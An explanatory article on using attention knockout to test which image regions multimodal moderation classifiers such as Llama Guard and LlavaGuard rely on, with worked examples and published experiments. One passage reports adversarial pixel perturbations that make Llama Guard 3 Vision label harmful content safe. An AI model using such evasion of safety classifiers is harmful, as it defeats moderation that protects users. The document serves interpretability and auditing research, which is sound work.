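# Attention knockout as a test of what multimodal moderation classifiers rely on

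## How a multimodal moderation classifier reaches a verdict

A multimodal moderation classifier takes an image and text and labels the content safe or unsafe under a written policy. Companies place these classifiers in front of chatbots and image generators, and researchers use them to clean large image collections. Most recent ones are guard models, which developers make by fine-tuning a vision-language model (a model that produces text or a label from an image and text) on moderation examples. When a guard model labels a picture "unsafe", a moderator or auditor may want to know which part of the picture led to the label. Attention knockout can test a proposed answer by blocking chosen positions inside the model from getting information from other positions. Researchers have developed the technique mostly on general vision-language models, and guard models differ from those, and from one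 another, in ways that affect the test.

### From picture to image tokens

Suppose a meme shows worshippers outside a mosque, with the words "Trash collection is on Tuesday" across the top. The photograph would be harmless without the words, as would the words over a photograph of bins. To label the meme correctly, a classifier has to combine the printed text, the scene and some knowledge about protected groups. *SingGuard* (2026), which introduces a guard model of the same name, compares many models on images alone and finds that hateful memes are the hardest category for all of them. No model scores above 0.87 on F1, a measure that combines the share of flagged items that are unsafe with the share of unsafe items that are flagged.

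The software around the model first divides the picture into tiles. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes this step for Llama Guard 4, a guard model with 12 billion parameters that Meta released in April 2025. Each tile is 336 by 336 pixels, and the software appends one more that holds the whole picture, shrunk to the same size. A vision encoder then divides each tile into small squares called image patches. With patches of 14 pixels a side, a common choice, one tile holds 24 × 24 = 576 patches. The encoder turns the patches into vectors, and a small network converts these into image tokens, which are vectors in the format that the language model uses for words. Some models merge neighbouring patches at this step, so that one image token covers several.

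Two things make it hard to block only "the patches of the worshippers". In a picture that spans several tiles, the worshippers appear in both the detailed tiles and the shrunken copy. The patches also exchange information inside the encoder, before the language model receives anything, so an image token for a patch of sky may carry some information about the people below it.

### How information moves to the verdict

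In most guard models, the image tokens join the text tokens (words or pieces of words) in one long sequence. Each position in the sequence has a vector of a few thousand numbers, which passes through a stack of layers, typically several dozen. Every layer adds something to the vector and passes the sum on. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Part of what a layer adds comes from a feed-forward network, which uses only that position's vector. The rest comes from attention, the only operation in the language model that moves information from one position to another.

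In attention, each position $i$ computes a query vector $q_i$, and each position $j$ supplies a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. Position $i$ then receives

$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The scaled product $q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$ is the attention score. The fraction is the softmax, which converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one. So $o_i$ is a weighted average of value vectors, and "position $i$ reads position $j$" means that $v_j$ enters this average with some weight. A layer runs many such computations side by side, the attention heads, each with its own queries, keys and values.

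The condition $j\le i$ is the causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. (Some models relax the mask within the image. In Gemma 3, Google's open vision-language model, image tokens attend to one another in both directions.) Because of the mask, the order of the prompt determines which text can take up image content, and this order differs between guard models.

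Llama Guard 4's prompt starts with the policy, followed by the picture, the user's message and a closing instruction. The policy tokens therefore can't attend to the picture, while the message and closing instruction can. *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) introduced a family of models that check an image against whatever policy the operator supplies. The sample code that AIML-TUDA, the Darmstadt group behind the model, publishes for version 1.2 instead puts the picture before the entire policy, including its nine categories and their lists of what an image may and may not contain, so every policy token can attend to the picture.

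The worshippers in the picture can thus influence such a model's verdict by two routes. In the direct route, the position that produces the verdict attends to their image tokens. In the text-mediated route, text tokens first take up the content in earlier layers, and the verdict position then attends to those text tokens. LlavaGuard's layout leaves a lot of text available for the second route. *Shieldstral* (2026) presents a 3-billion-parameter guard model from Mistral AI that puts the policy question before the picture, so only the text accompanying the picture and a few formatting tokens come between the image and the verdict.

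Llama Guard 3 Vision is fine-tuned from Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision model with 11 billion parameters (Chi, Karn and colleagues, *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, 2024). Its encoder rescales a picture into four chunks of 560 by 560 pixels. Text positions read the encoder's output through cross-attention layers placed between the ordinary layers, rather than from image tokens in the text sequence. Blocking a patch therefore means intervening in the cross-attention layers, and a procedure written for LlavaGuard will not work here unchanged.

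### The verdict margin and the output formats

After the last layer, the model converts a position's final vector into one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. The answer position is the position whose output gives the verdict. If the verdict is several words long, the term covers every position that produces one of them.

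The most useful single quantity at the answer position is the verdict margin, the logit of "unsafe" minus the logit of "safe":

$$m = z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}}$$

A positive margin means that the model scores "unsafe" higher than "safe". Suppose the meme gets logits of 3.1 for "unsafe" and 1.0 for "safe". The margin is 2.1, and "unsafe" has 89% of the probability that the two words share. If an intervention lowers the margin to 0.4, that share falls to 60%. The verdict is still "unsafe", so the flip rate (the fraction of inputs whose verdict changes) would not reflect this effect, even though most of the margin has gone.

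Shieldstral runs once and computes its safety score as a softmax over the logits of "yes" and "no" alone, with a threshold of 0.5. The score passes the threshold exactly when the "yes" logit is larger. For most question phrasings in the image training data, "yes" means unsafe, but about 30% ask the inverse question, such as whether an image is safe from violence, and there "yes" means safe.

The two Llama Guard models write "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" they add a line listing the codes of the violated categories, such as S10 for hate. The answer position is normally the last position of the prompt, but it comes later if the model writes line breaks first. LlavaGuard writes a structured record with a rating ("Safe" or "Unsafe"), a category, and a prose rationale. Its answer position is a few tokens into the model's own output, just before the value of the rating. AIML-TUDA's sample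 code samples the output at a low temperature (0.2), so a borderline picture may receive different ratings on different runs. The margin at a fixed answer position doesn't have this sampling noise.

Other recent guard models depart from this format. Singh, Doshi and colleagues at NVIDIA built Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety on the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 (*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, 2026). It has a direct mode that gives the label at once and a reasoning mode that writes a short trace first. It can also label the user's input and an assistant's reply together, which produces two verdicts at two answer positions. The guard model in *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) always reasons before it gives a result. *SafeAtlas Guard 4B* outputs a single risk value, four learned thresholds and probabilities over five levels from "safe core" to "unsafe core",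 so it has no pair of verdict words whose scores can be subtracted. An auditor would have to replace the margin with the distance between the risk value and the relevant threshold.

Meta's documentation still calls Llama Guard 4 its latest safeguard model, and version 1.2 appears to be the newest LlavaGuard. Researchers continue to compare new systems with both, and with Llama Guard 3 Vision, as *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) did in August. Standard baselines can still perform poorly on some tasks. On the test set of Helff and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 Vision caught 0.56% of the unsafe images. In *SingGuard*'s image-only comparison, its F1 was 0.0025 on weapons and 0.19 on violence. Both sets of results come from developers of competing models, and both tests use the model outside its purpose, which is to moderate conversations about images. Meta likewise warns that Llama Guard 4 is not designed to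 classify an image without text. An audit has to start from verdicts the model gives on the kind of input it was made for, because it makes little sense to ask which region produced an "unsafe" label when the model almost never gives one.

### Where a flagged region comes from

None of the labels above includes a location. "Unsafe, S10", for example, applies to the whole input. The flagged region, which is the part of the image that a person or program identifies as the reason for the verdict, has to come from a source other than the label.

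A moderator can use the policy to outline the worshippers, the caption, or both by hand. The outline shows what should matter and doesn't depend on the model being tested. People may disagree about where to draw the outline. Chi and colleagues mention a picture of several objects with the question "how do I buy this", where even the correct label depends on which object the user means. Moderation datasets seldom help, because their labels usually describe whole images. The LlavaGuard training data, for example, gives each image a rating, a category and a rationale.

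The auditor can instead choose the region from a heatmap, which scores each patch of the image. The scores may come from attention weights, from gradients (how fast the margin changes as the pixels change), or from covering parts of the image one at a time. The auditor keeps the highest-scoring patches, so weaknesses in the scoring method carry over to the chosen region.

The remaining source is the model's stated reason. LlavaGuard's rationale might mention "a group of Muslim worshippers", and someone then has to match those words to image patches. There is good reason to treat such a rationale as a hypothesis. LlavaGuard generates its rating before its rationale, so under the causal mask the rationale's words cannot have influenced the rating. Helff and colleagues also generated the training rationales synthetically, using prompts that already contained the rating and category, and applied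 human supervision only to those two fields. In a later user study of the model's output, participants agreed with 88% of the ratings and 81% of the rationales. The figure for rationales measures whether they suit the picture and the policy, which they can do without reflecting how the model arrived at the rating.

### Three meanings of "relied on"

Suppose the flagged region shows the worshippers, and an auditor reports that "the classifier relied on this region". That sentence could mean any of three things, each requiring different evidence.

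The claim could be about the picture, meaning that the verdict would have been different if the worshippers had been absent. An auditor can test this without access to the model's internals by editing the worshippers out of the image and running the classifier again, though the result may depend on what fills the gap.

It could also mean that, in the normal run on the unedited meme, information about the worshippers reached the answer position and moved the margin. This can be true even if removing them would not change the verdict. For example, if the caption contained a slur, the caption alone would be enough for an "unsafe" verdict, but the image of the people it targets might still have raised the margin further.

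Or the auditor may mean that the verdict depends on a particular internal route, for instance that "unsafe" turns into "safe" once the answer position can no longer attend to the worshippers' image tokens. Knockout tests this kind of claim most directly. A verdict can depend completely on the worshippers being in the picture without needing the direct route, because in a model such as LlavaGuard the policy tokens may have absorbed the relevant content several layers earlier.

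Published claims about guard models tend to conflate which inputs can change a verdict with which inputs the model uses in an ordinary run. Chi and colleagues altered the pixels of images in 100 harmful conversations to make Llama Guard 3 Vision answer "safe". With changes of at most 8 steps out of 255 per colour value, the share of harmful cases classified as safe rose from 21% to 70% when the model was labelling the user's prompt, but only from 6% to 22% when it was labelling the assistant's response. They conclude that when classifying responses, the model relies primarily on the response itself. The experiment supports this well as a claim about which inputs can change the verdict, but it was not designed to test whether the model also uses the image when there is no attack.

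Which meaning matters depends on who is asking. A user appealing a removal wants to know whether the post would have stayed up without the sign in the background. An engineer fixing a false alarm needs to know which path inside the model led to the mistake.

### Why high attention does not settle the matter

The model already computes attention weights, so it is easy to plot how much weight the answer position gives to each image token. But high weights on the tokens showing the worshippers don't necessarily mean that the classifier relied on those tokens.

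Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace disputed this inference in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They trained recurrent networks with an attention layer, an older design than the transformer, on text classification, question answering and inference between sentences. The attention weights often agreed only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changes without the word. They could also often shuffle the weights, or construct a very different set, and get nearly the same prediction.

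Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They argued that a network learns its attention weights together with all its other parameters, so substituting made-up weights for one input at a time shows little about what the trained model does. They trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention, which proved harder than altering the weights after training. They also transplanted attention weights into a simpler network, where the originally learned weights worked better than the adversarial ones, so the weights do hold information about the task. But on some of the datasets, a model with equal weights on every word did about as well as one with learned attention, so the weights there can hardly explain much. Wiegreffe and Pinter defended attention as one possible explanation, whose worth has to be tested for each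 model and task. That is much weaker than claiming that a high weight on a word proves the prediction depended on it.

The formula above shows why the gap remains in a guard model. The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ multiplies a value vector. If that vector is close to zero, or points in a direction that doesn't affect the difference between "safe" and "unsafe", the answer position can give the worshippers' image tokens a weight of 0.6 without changing the margin. So a high weight doesn't show that the normal run used information about the worshippers to reach the verdict. Even if it did, the caption might have been enough to produce the same label, and other heads, other layers or the text tokens might have supplied the same information if this connection had been blocked. Low attention is also inconclusive, because an answer position that barely attends to the image tokens may get all the relevant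 information about the worshippers from the text.

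## How attention knockout works

Attention knockout comes from research on how text-only language models recall facts. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues gave models unfinished sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the next word should be "Apple". Predicting that word at the last position of the prompt requires information about both the subject (Beats Music) and the relation (ownership). Only attention moves information between positions, so the researchers blocked attention from the last position to chosen words in chosen layers and measured how far the probability of the correct word fell.

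Geva and colleagues tested GPT-2 (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion) on about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model completed correctly. They blocked the last position from attending to either the subject's tokens or the remaining tokens, over a window of nine consecutive layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, and repeated this with the window at every depth. Blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the correct word by up to 60%. Blocking the remaining tokens lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. They concluded that the last position receives information about the relation first and about the subject later.

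In a follow-up on GPT-2, the researchers blocked all of the subject's tokens except one. When they left the subject's last token unblocked, the model usually still made the same prediction. When they left a different one unblocked, the prediction's probability typically fell by 50% to 100%. Earlier layers had evidently moved the information the model needed from the other tokens to the last one. Image information can likewise end up at a different position from the one where it entered.

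### The mask

Write $s_{ij}=q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d$ for the attention score between a reading position $i$ and an earlier position $j$. Knockout adds a mask $M_{ij}$ to the score before the softmax:

$$\alpha'_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij}+M_{ij})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(s_{im}+M_{im})},\qquad M_{ij}=\begin{cases}-\infty & \text{if } i \text{ may not read } j\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Since $\exp(-\infty)=0$, the blocked position gets a weight of exactly zero. The causal mask hides later positions in the same way, so knockout only adds entries to a mask the model already has. The auditor applies knockout in every attention head of the chosen layers.

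The procedure needs little change for vision-language models. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) add $-\infty$ to the attention scores between chosen text positions and the image tokens, and keep everything the model computed before the intervention. The image tokens stay in the sequence, and any position outside the mask can still attend to them. Painting over the worshippers in the meme would change much more, because the vision encoder would also produce different vectors for the surrounding patches.

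### From a flagged region to a result

To test the claim about the worshippers, an auditor maps the flagged region to image tokens, then chooses which positions to block from attending to those tokens and in which layers. The auditor runs the model with and without this mask and records the margin and verdict for each run. What the result means depends on which tokens, positions and layers the auditor chose.

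The auditor has to work out which image tokens cover the region. Suppose the software splits a picture of 672 by 672 pixels into four tiles of 336 by 336 and appends a half-size copy of the whole picture. The worshippers fill a box in the upper-left tile, from pixel 98 to 182 across and from 140 to 224 down. With patches of 14 by 14 pixels, the box covers 6 columns and 6 rows, or 36 patches. In the copy, the box touches 4 columns and 3 rows, which adds 12 patches. Blocking only the first 36 would leave the model a smaller but complete image of the worshippers. If the model merges each two-by-two group of patches, the 36 patches in the tile fall into 12 image tokens, which also cover 12 patches outside the box, so blocking the worshippers also blocks some of the background.

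Some models also store image content at positions that correspond to no patch. *The Narrow Gate* (2024) covers Chameleon, a family of models trained on images and text together from the start. When the researchers blocked text tokens from attending to a single marker token after the image, the 7-billion-parameter version's score on visual questions fell from 0.51 to 0.25, and its captioning score on one dataset fell from 0.34 to 0.04. In such a model, knocking out the worshippers' patches could have little effect even though the verdict depends on them. Guard models mostly use other designs, but they also put formatting tokens around the image, and an auditor should test those tokens separately.

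The choice of reading positions determines which flow of information the test blocks. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, in *What's in the Image?* (2024), compare blocking attention to the image from the generated words, from the words of the prompt, and from both. If a guard model's first output token is its verdict, blocking only the generated positions would not affect that verdict, because the last position of the prompt predicts the first output token, as Osaka and colleagues point out. Image tokens can also be reading positions. *From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026), a study of how models separate the objects in a picture, tests how patches influence one another by blocking all image tokens from attending to the patches of one object class, in every layer of the language model.

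Geva and colleagues block attention in a moving window of layers. Osaka and colleagues, like Kaduri and colleagues, instead block it in every layer from some layer $\ell$ to the last and vary $\ell$. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same scheme to find a handoff point, the first $\ell$ for which at least half of the originally correct answers stay correct when the image is blocked, after adjusting for the score floor. The table shows how these choices change what the knockout tests.

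| Positions blocked from the region's tokens | Layers | What a large fall in the margin suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Answer position | All | The verdict depends on the direct route |
| Answer position | A moving window | The answer position takes up something important in those layers |
| Answer position | From $\ell$ to the last | The answer position had not yet taken up all it needed before layer $\ell$ |
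| Text between the picture and the answer position | All | The verdict depends on the text-mediated route |
| All positions outside the region | All | The verdict depends on the region's tokens by some route inside the language model |

For the last two steps, the runs with and without the mask should otherwise be identical. Osaka and colleagues found that batching alone changed some of the longer generated answers. On one set of 50 images, the same knockout lowered accuracy by 24 percentage points in one setting and 28 in another. With a guard model such as LlavaGuard, which writes the opening of a record before the rating, the auditor should also supply the same opening in both runs. Otherwise, the mask may change the opening, and the two margins would come from different contexts.

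Recording the margin for each picture as well as the flip rate is useful because a knockout may correct some verdicts and spoil others, which an average can hide. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a case where blocking helped. They tested six language models on prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is", and from some layer onward let the last position read only itself and the first token. This raised Llama 3.1's accuracy on the negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%, because attention in the later layers had been promoting answers like "frog". The higher figure is probably somewhat optimistic, since it comes from the starting layer that scored best on the same prompts. A flip after knockout can therefore mean that the blocked connection was causing a mistake, which is what an engineer investigating a false alarm would hope to find.

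### Leakage around the block

Geva and colleagues warn that their method does not account for information that passed between two positions in earlier layers. Suppose an auditor blocks the answer position from attending to the worshippers' tokens in layers 20 to 28. If information from those tokens reached the answer position in layer 12, it is already in that position's residual stream, and the mask does not remove it.

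This is one reason why Geva and colleagues block a range of layers. When they blocked the relation's tokens in GPT-2 one layer at a time, the probability of the correct word hardly changed, while wider windows clearly lowered it. The model apparently takes up the relation over several layers, so blocking one of them has little effect. An auditor who finds no effect from blocking single layers has learned very little. But wider windows also disturb the computation more, and the drop grows with the width, so effect sizes can be compared only between windows of equal width.

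Blocking the answer position's attention to the image patches in all layers stops it from reading them directly in early layers, but their information can still reach it through the text tokens. The vision encoder also mixes information between patches, and no mask in the language model can undo that, so even the knockout in the last row of the table is not equivalent to removing the worshippers from the picture.

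Leakage therefore matters most when the margin barely changes. Geva and colleagues argue that if removing a connection causes a large drop, the connection is critical regardless of what else leaked. That seems right about leakage, but a large drop can have another cause, as the example below shows.

### A worked example with one head

Take an invented model in which a single attention head determines the verdict. The answer position reads four tokens. Each contributes to the margin in proportion to its weight:

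| Token | Weight | Contribution per unit of weight | Weight after blocking the flagged patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patch (worshippers) | 0.4 | +5 | 0 |
| Background patch | 0.1 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Question token | 0.3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Start token | 0.2 | −1 | 0.33 |

The margin is $0.4\times5-0.2\times1=1.8$. A softmax over "safe" and "unsafe" gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.86. After the auditor blocks the flagged patch, the remaining weights are each divided by 0.6 so that they sum to one again. The margin is now −0.33, the probability of "unsafe" falls to 0.42, and the verdict changes to "safe".

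Now suppose the question token attended to the worshippers' patch in an earlier layer and copied some of its content, so that it contributes +4 per unit of weight. The margin starts at $2.0+1.2-0.2=3.0$. Blocking attention from the answer position to the patch lowers the margin to $0.5\times4-0.33=1.67$, which gives a probability of 0.84, so the verdict is still "unsafe". An auditor who looked only at the verdict might conclude that the classifier had not relied on the worshippers, even though all the positive contributions to the margin come from them.

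To close this route, the auditor also blocks the question token from attending to the patch in the earlier layers. The question token then has nothing to copy, its contribution returns to 0, and the margin drops to −0.33 as before. Blocking the answer position from attending to the question token would also flip the verdict, at a margin of −0.67. But that would remove everything the question token carries, including the user's words, so the flip would not show that the verdict depends on the worshippers in particular. Researchers have found that in some tasks, real models pass a great deal of image content through the text.

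Knockout can also flip a verdict when the blocked patch contributes nothing. In a different head, a patch with a weight of 0.6 contributes 0, a text token with a weight of 0.4 contributes +2 per unit of weight, and the rest of the model adds a constant −1. The margin is $0.8-1=-0.2$, so the verdict is "safe". Blocking the patch raises the text token's weight from 0.4 to 1, and the margin becomes $2-1=+1$. The verdict changes to "unsafe" only because the text token got more weight, but the change makes the patch look like evidence of harmlessness.

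### Renormalisation and attention sinks

This second effect is called renormalisation. If the blocked tokens had a total weight of $\beta$ in a head, every remaining weight grows by a factor of $1/(1-\beta)$. Let $c_{\text{block}}$ and $c_{\text{keep}}$ be the average contributions per unit of weight of the blocked and remaining tokens. For a single head, the margin changes by

$$\Delta m=\beta\,(c_{\text{keep}}-c_{\text{block}})$$

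In the false alarm, $\beta=0.6$, $c_{\text{keep}}=2$ and $c_{\text{block}}=0$, which gives +1.2. So knockout measures how the blocked content differs from the average of whatever replaces it. The formula also implies that if the blocked and remaining tokens contribute about the same, the margin hardly moves, however much information the blocked tokens carried.

An alternative is to leave the weights alone and replace the blocked token's value vector with zeros, so that the change is $-\beta\,c_{\text{block}}$. Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023) proposed this as Value Zeroing in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* and evaluated it on text encoders. Geva and colleagues describe its blocking effect as the same as knockout's. Both methods cut the same connection, but the resulting margins can differ. In the false alarm, Value Zeroing leaves the margin at −0.2 and the verdict at "safe",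 as it should. In the first example, Value Zeroing gives a margin of −0.2 and knockout gives −0.33, and both flip the verdict.

Value Zeroing shrinks the head's output because the remaining weights no longer sum to one. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) compares leaving these weights unchanged with rescaling them, in language models that search long texts. With rescaling, models often needed considerably fewer tokens to keep their original performance, though this varied with the model and with how much performance loss the researchers tolerated. Neither method is neutral, so running both is a useful check, and it takes little compute. If only knockout changes the classifier's verdict, renormalisation is the likely explanation.

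A single patch among hundreds usually has too little weight for this to matter. The exception is an attention sink, a token that attracts a large share of attention whatever the input is about. Because softmax weights must sum to one, a head must distribute all its weight even when no token is useful to it. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) explains that the surplus typically goes to the first token, whose value vector is close to zero. Zhou and colleagues found that, averaged over all layers and heads, the last position of their prompts gave between 63.9% and 79.5% of its attention to the first token and itself combined, depending on the model.

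If the start token has a weight of 0.7 and contributes nothing, blocking it multiplies every other weight by 3.3. Geva and colleagues noticed that blocking the first position substantially lowered the probability of the correct word, whichever word was in that position. When they repeated the main experiment with the first position always readable, the greatest drop from blocking the subject was 40% instead of 60%. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the drop from blocking the other tokens shrank from about 20% to under 5%. The two peaks remained, so the conclusion about the order of events still holds, but a good part of the measured effect came from blocking the sink. An auditor who blocks text tokens for comparison should keep the start token readable. The sink may also be at another position. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces that model's sink to three interacting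 components and finds that disrupting any of them can weaken, remove or move it.

Image tokens can be sinks too. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found image tokens in LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, that drew high attention from every word, whether "knife" or "cup", and had little to do with either. Masking these tokens did not noticeably harm the answers. If an auditor takes the flagged region from an attention heatmap, that region may consist largely of such tokens. An unchanged verdict would then show that the heatmap was misleading, but not whether the classifier used the worshippers.

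How common visual sinks are depends mainly on the underlying language model. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) examined ten recent vision-language models. In seven of them, visual sinks received between a quarter and four fifths of the attention within the image at the layer where they were strongest. In two InternVL models with the same vision encoder but different language models, the share was 2% in one and 24% in the other.

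Zhang and colleagues then altered the sinks' key vectors so that they no longer attracted attention. In the four models that had sinks and used full attention, the weight returned to the text sink, accuracy moved by at most three points, and the probabilities for the first output token barely changed. This was gentler than a knockout, which spreads the freed weight over all remaining tokens in proportion to what they already had. Gemma 4, Google's open model family, behaved differently. Most of its layers attend only within a sliding window, and the question is often too far from the start of the prompt to reach the text sink. A few image tokens act as sinks instead, but they have value vectors of normal size and dominate the output of their layers, so the model uses what they contain. An auditor therefore can't dismiss a patch as an empty sink just because it attracts attention in every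 picture.

Some language models reduce this problem by including a learned extra term in the softmax, which acts as a phantom token that absorbs weight and contributes nothing. According to *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026), the phantom token receives 34% to 48% of the attention in gpt-oss-20b, an open language model from OpenAI. In such a model, part of the weight freed by a knockout goes to the phantom token, so the surviving tokens gain less.

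### Cross-attention, bidirectional and recurrent models

The procedure so far applies to models that put image and text tokens in one sequence. Llama Guard 3 Vision keeps them separate and uses cross-attention layers. The keys and values in those layers combine features from several layers of the vision encoder, as *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes for the base model, Llama 3.2 Vision. The auditor adds $-\infty$ to the attention scores as before, but only in the cross-attention layers.

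The softmax in a cross-attention layer covers only image tokens, which makes renormalisation stronger. With the weights from the worked example, the flagged patch and the background patch would split all the attention, at 0.8 and 0.2. Blocking the flagged patch would raise the background patch's weight from 0.2 to 1, so the text would receive five times as much background as before. If the auditor blocks the entire image, the denominator of the softmax is zero and no valid weights remain, so the layer's output has to be set to zero instead.

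*Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) does something similar by switching off whole cross-attention layers in the 90-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 Vision. The model kept 103.5% of its normal performance on a set of visual benchmarks with only the cross-attention layers between layers 10 and 65 active, compared with 39.5% with only the others active. An auditor who blocked image patches only in layers outside the important range would therefore risk a false negative. That range has to be found again for the 11-billion-parameter model behind the guard. In that smaller model, *Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features* (2025) finds that the same image tokens attract attention across the cross-attention layers. An intervention is needed to determine whether those tokens are attention sinks or important content.

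Here too, image information can reach the answer position through other text positions, because the ordinary layers pass it along. Blocking only the answer position therefore leaves this route open, as in LlavaGuard.

Older classifiers often have no causal mask. *VisualBERT* (2019) introduced a model that processes words and image regions in one transformer, where every position can attend to every other. Each image token represents a box found by an object detector. The boxes can overlap, so the worshippers may each have their own box and also appear in a larger one around the crowd. The auditor has to block all of these boxes.

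VisualBERT's lack of a causal mask also changes what a blocked token contains. In LlavaGuard, an image token can't contain information from words that come after it. In VisualBERT, the token for the worshippers may have absorbed information from the caption about trash collection, so blocking the answer position from attending to it may also remove part of the caption's influence. To test whether the classifier combines picture and caption in its intermediate layers, the auditor can block attention between them in both directions while letting the answer position attend to both. *VLA-Trace* (2026) applies this two-way block to π0.5, a robot-control model whose backbone has bidirectional attention. If the classifier's verdict stayed the same under this block, the answer position could still have combined picture and caption itself.

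Attention knockout needs adjusting for two other designs. *ViLBERT* (2019) processes image and text in separate streams that exchange information only in co-attention layers, where each stream attends to the other, so the knockout mask has to go into those layers in both streams. *Unified VLP*, the model in *Unified Vision-Language Pre-Training for Image Captioning and VQA* (2019), alternates during training between a bidirectional mask and one that hides later words. Information can therefore take different routes through the same weights depending on the mask, so the auditor has to use the mask the classifier runs with in practice.

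In some recent models, most layers have no attention scores to mask. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* leaves Qwen3.5 out of its knockout comparison because most of that model's blocks are recurrent, meaning they carry a running summary of the sequence from token to token. Once the worshippers' tokens have entered that summary, there is no single connection from them to the answer position to mask. An auditor could still mask the few attention layers, but an unchanged verdict would mean very little because the recurrent layers could have carried the information.

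## Blocking the patches of a single object in LLaVA

The closest published experiment to a flagged-region test uses everyday objects rather than policy violations. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) showed LLaVA-1.5 photographs of objects such as a cup on a seat. They measured how often the model could still name the cup after they altered or blocked the image tokens at its location. LLaVA-1.5 avoids some of the complications of guard models because it turns each picture into a single grid of 576 image tokens, one per patch, with no tiles or shrunken copy.

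The photographs came from COCO, a public collection in which annotators outlined the objects. Neo and colleagues chose pictures with few annotated objects, where the target object appeared once and covered roughly 2% to 4% of the image. Because models often guess objects from the surroundings, the researchers also made a copy of each picture with noise over the object. They kept the 4,318 pictures for which the model named the object in the original but not in the copy. So before they changed anything inside the model, they knew that its answer depended on the object being in the picture.

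### Replacing the object's content

The researchers asked the model to describe the image, to answer "Is there a cup in this image?", and to answer hand-written questions about 100 pictures, such as "What is on the seat?". For the hand-written questions, they began the model's response with "It is a", so that the next word had to be the answer. This third task is the most similar to that of a guard model, which gives its verdict at a fixed answer position.

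The object's own tokens were those of the patches that contained it, 12.6 on average. Two larger sets added one or two rings of neighbouring patches. The researchers replaced the chosen tokens with the average image token from 50,000 other photographs before they entered the language model, so no later position could get the original content from those tokens. The table gives the share of originally correct answers that LLaVA-1.5 got wrong after the replacement.

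| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes/no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Object and one ring | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Object and two rings | 60 | 77% | 64% | 92% |
| Highest gradient scores | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Register tokens | 3.1 | 5% | 0% | 3% |

The paper's headline figure, a fall in identification accuracy of over 70%, thus holds for two of the three tasks, and only when the replaced tokens include a buffer around the object. Replacing the object's tokens alone left at least two thirds of the answers intact. The 40 tokens that a gradient-based method ranked as most important mattered less than the 33 tokens in and around the outlined object, so gradient-based heatmaps may be a poor guide to which tokens the model relies on.

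Every LLaVA-1.5 percentage for the first two tasks is a multiple of 1/39 or, for random tokens, 1/41. These results seem to come from about 40 pictures rather than 4,318, so differences of a few points mean little. The gap between object and random tokens is far too large to be explained by the small sample. It also appears in LLaVA-Phi, a related model with a different language model, where replacing the object and one ring spoiled between 83% and 96% of the answers.

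### Blocking the answer position

Replacing these tokens shows that the model needs their content, but not which positions retrieve it. To find that out, Neo and colleagues used attention knockout on the open questions. They blocked the answer position (here the "a" of "It is a") from attending to the object's tokens, first over windows of about ten layers and then over all layers. The table gives the model's performance relative to an unblocked run.

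| Tokens hidden from the answer position | Layers 1–10 | 5–14 | 11–20 | 15–24 | 21–31 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Object and one ring | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Object and two rings | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| All image tokens except the object and one ring | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

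The direct route matters for some questions, mostly in the middle-to-late layers. Hiding about 33 tokens in every layer did more damage than hiding the other 540 or so. Those other tokens mattered most in the first ten layers, which Neo and colleagues interpret as the model taking in the broader scene before the object. The experiment has no control region, though. An auditor would want to know what happens when the answer position can't attend to 33 tokens in an equally compact patch of background.

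When the tokens for the object and one ring around it were replaced, LLaVA still answered 13% of the open questions correctly. When the same tokens were only hidden from the answer position, in all layers, it answered 67% correctly. So for at least half of the questions, content from these tokens reached the answer by another route, through the words of the prompt or through other image tokens. This may be why later experiments have found little effect from blocking the final position alone.

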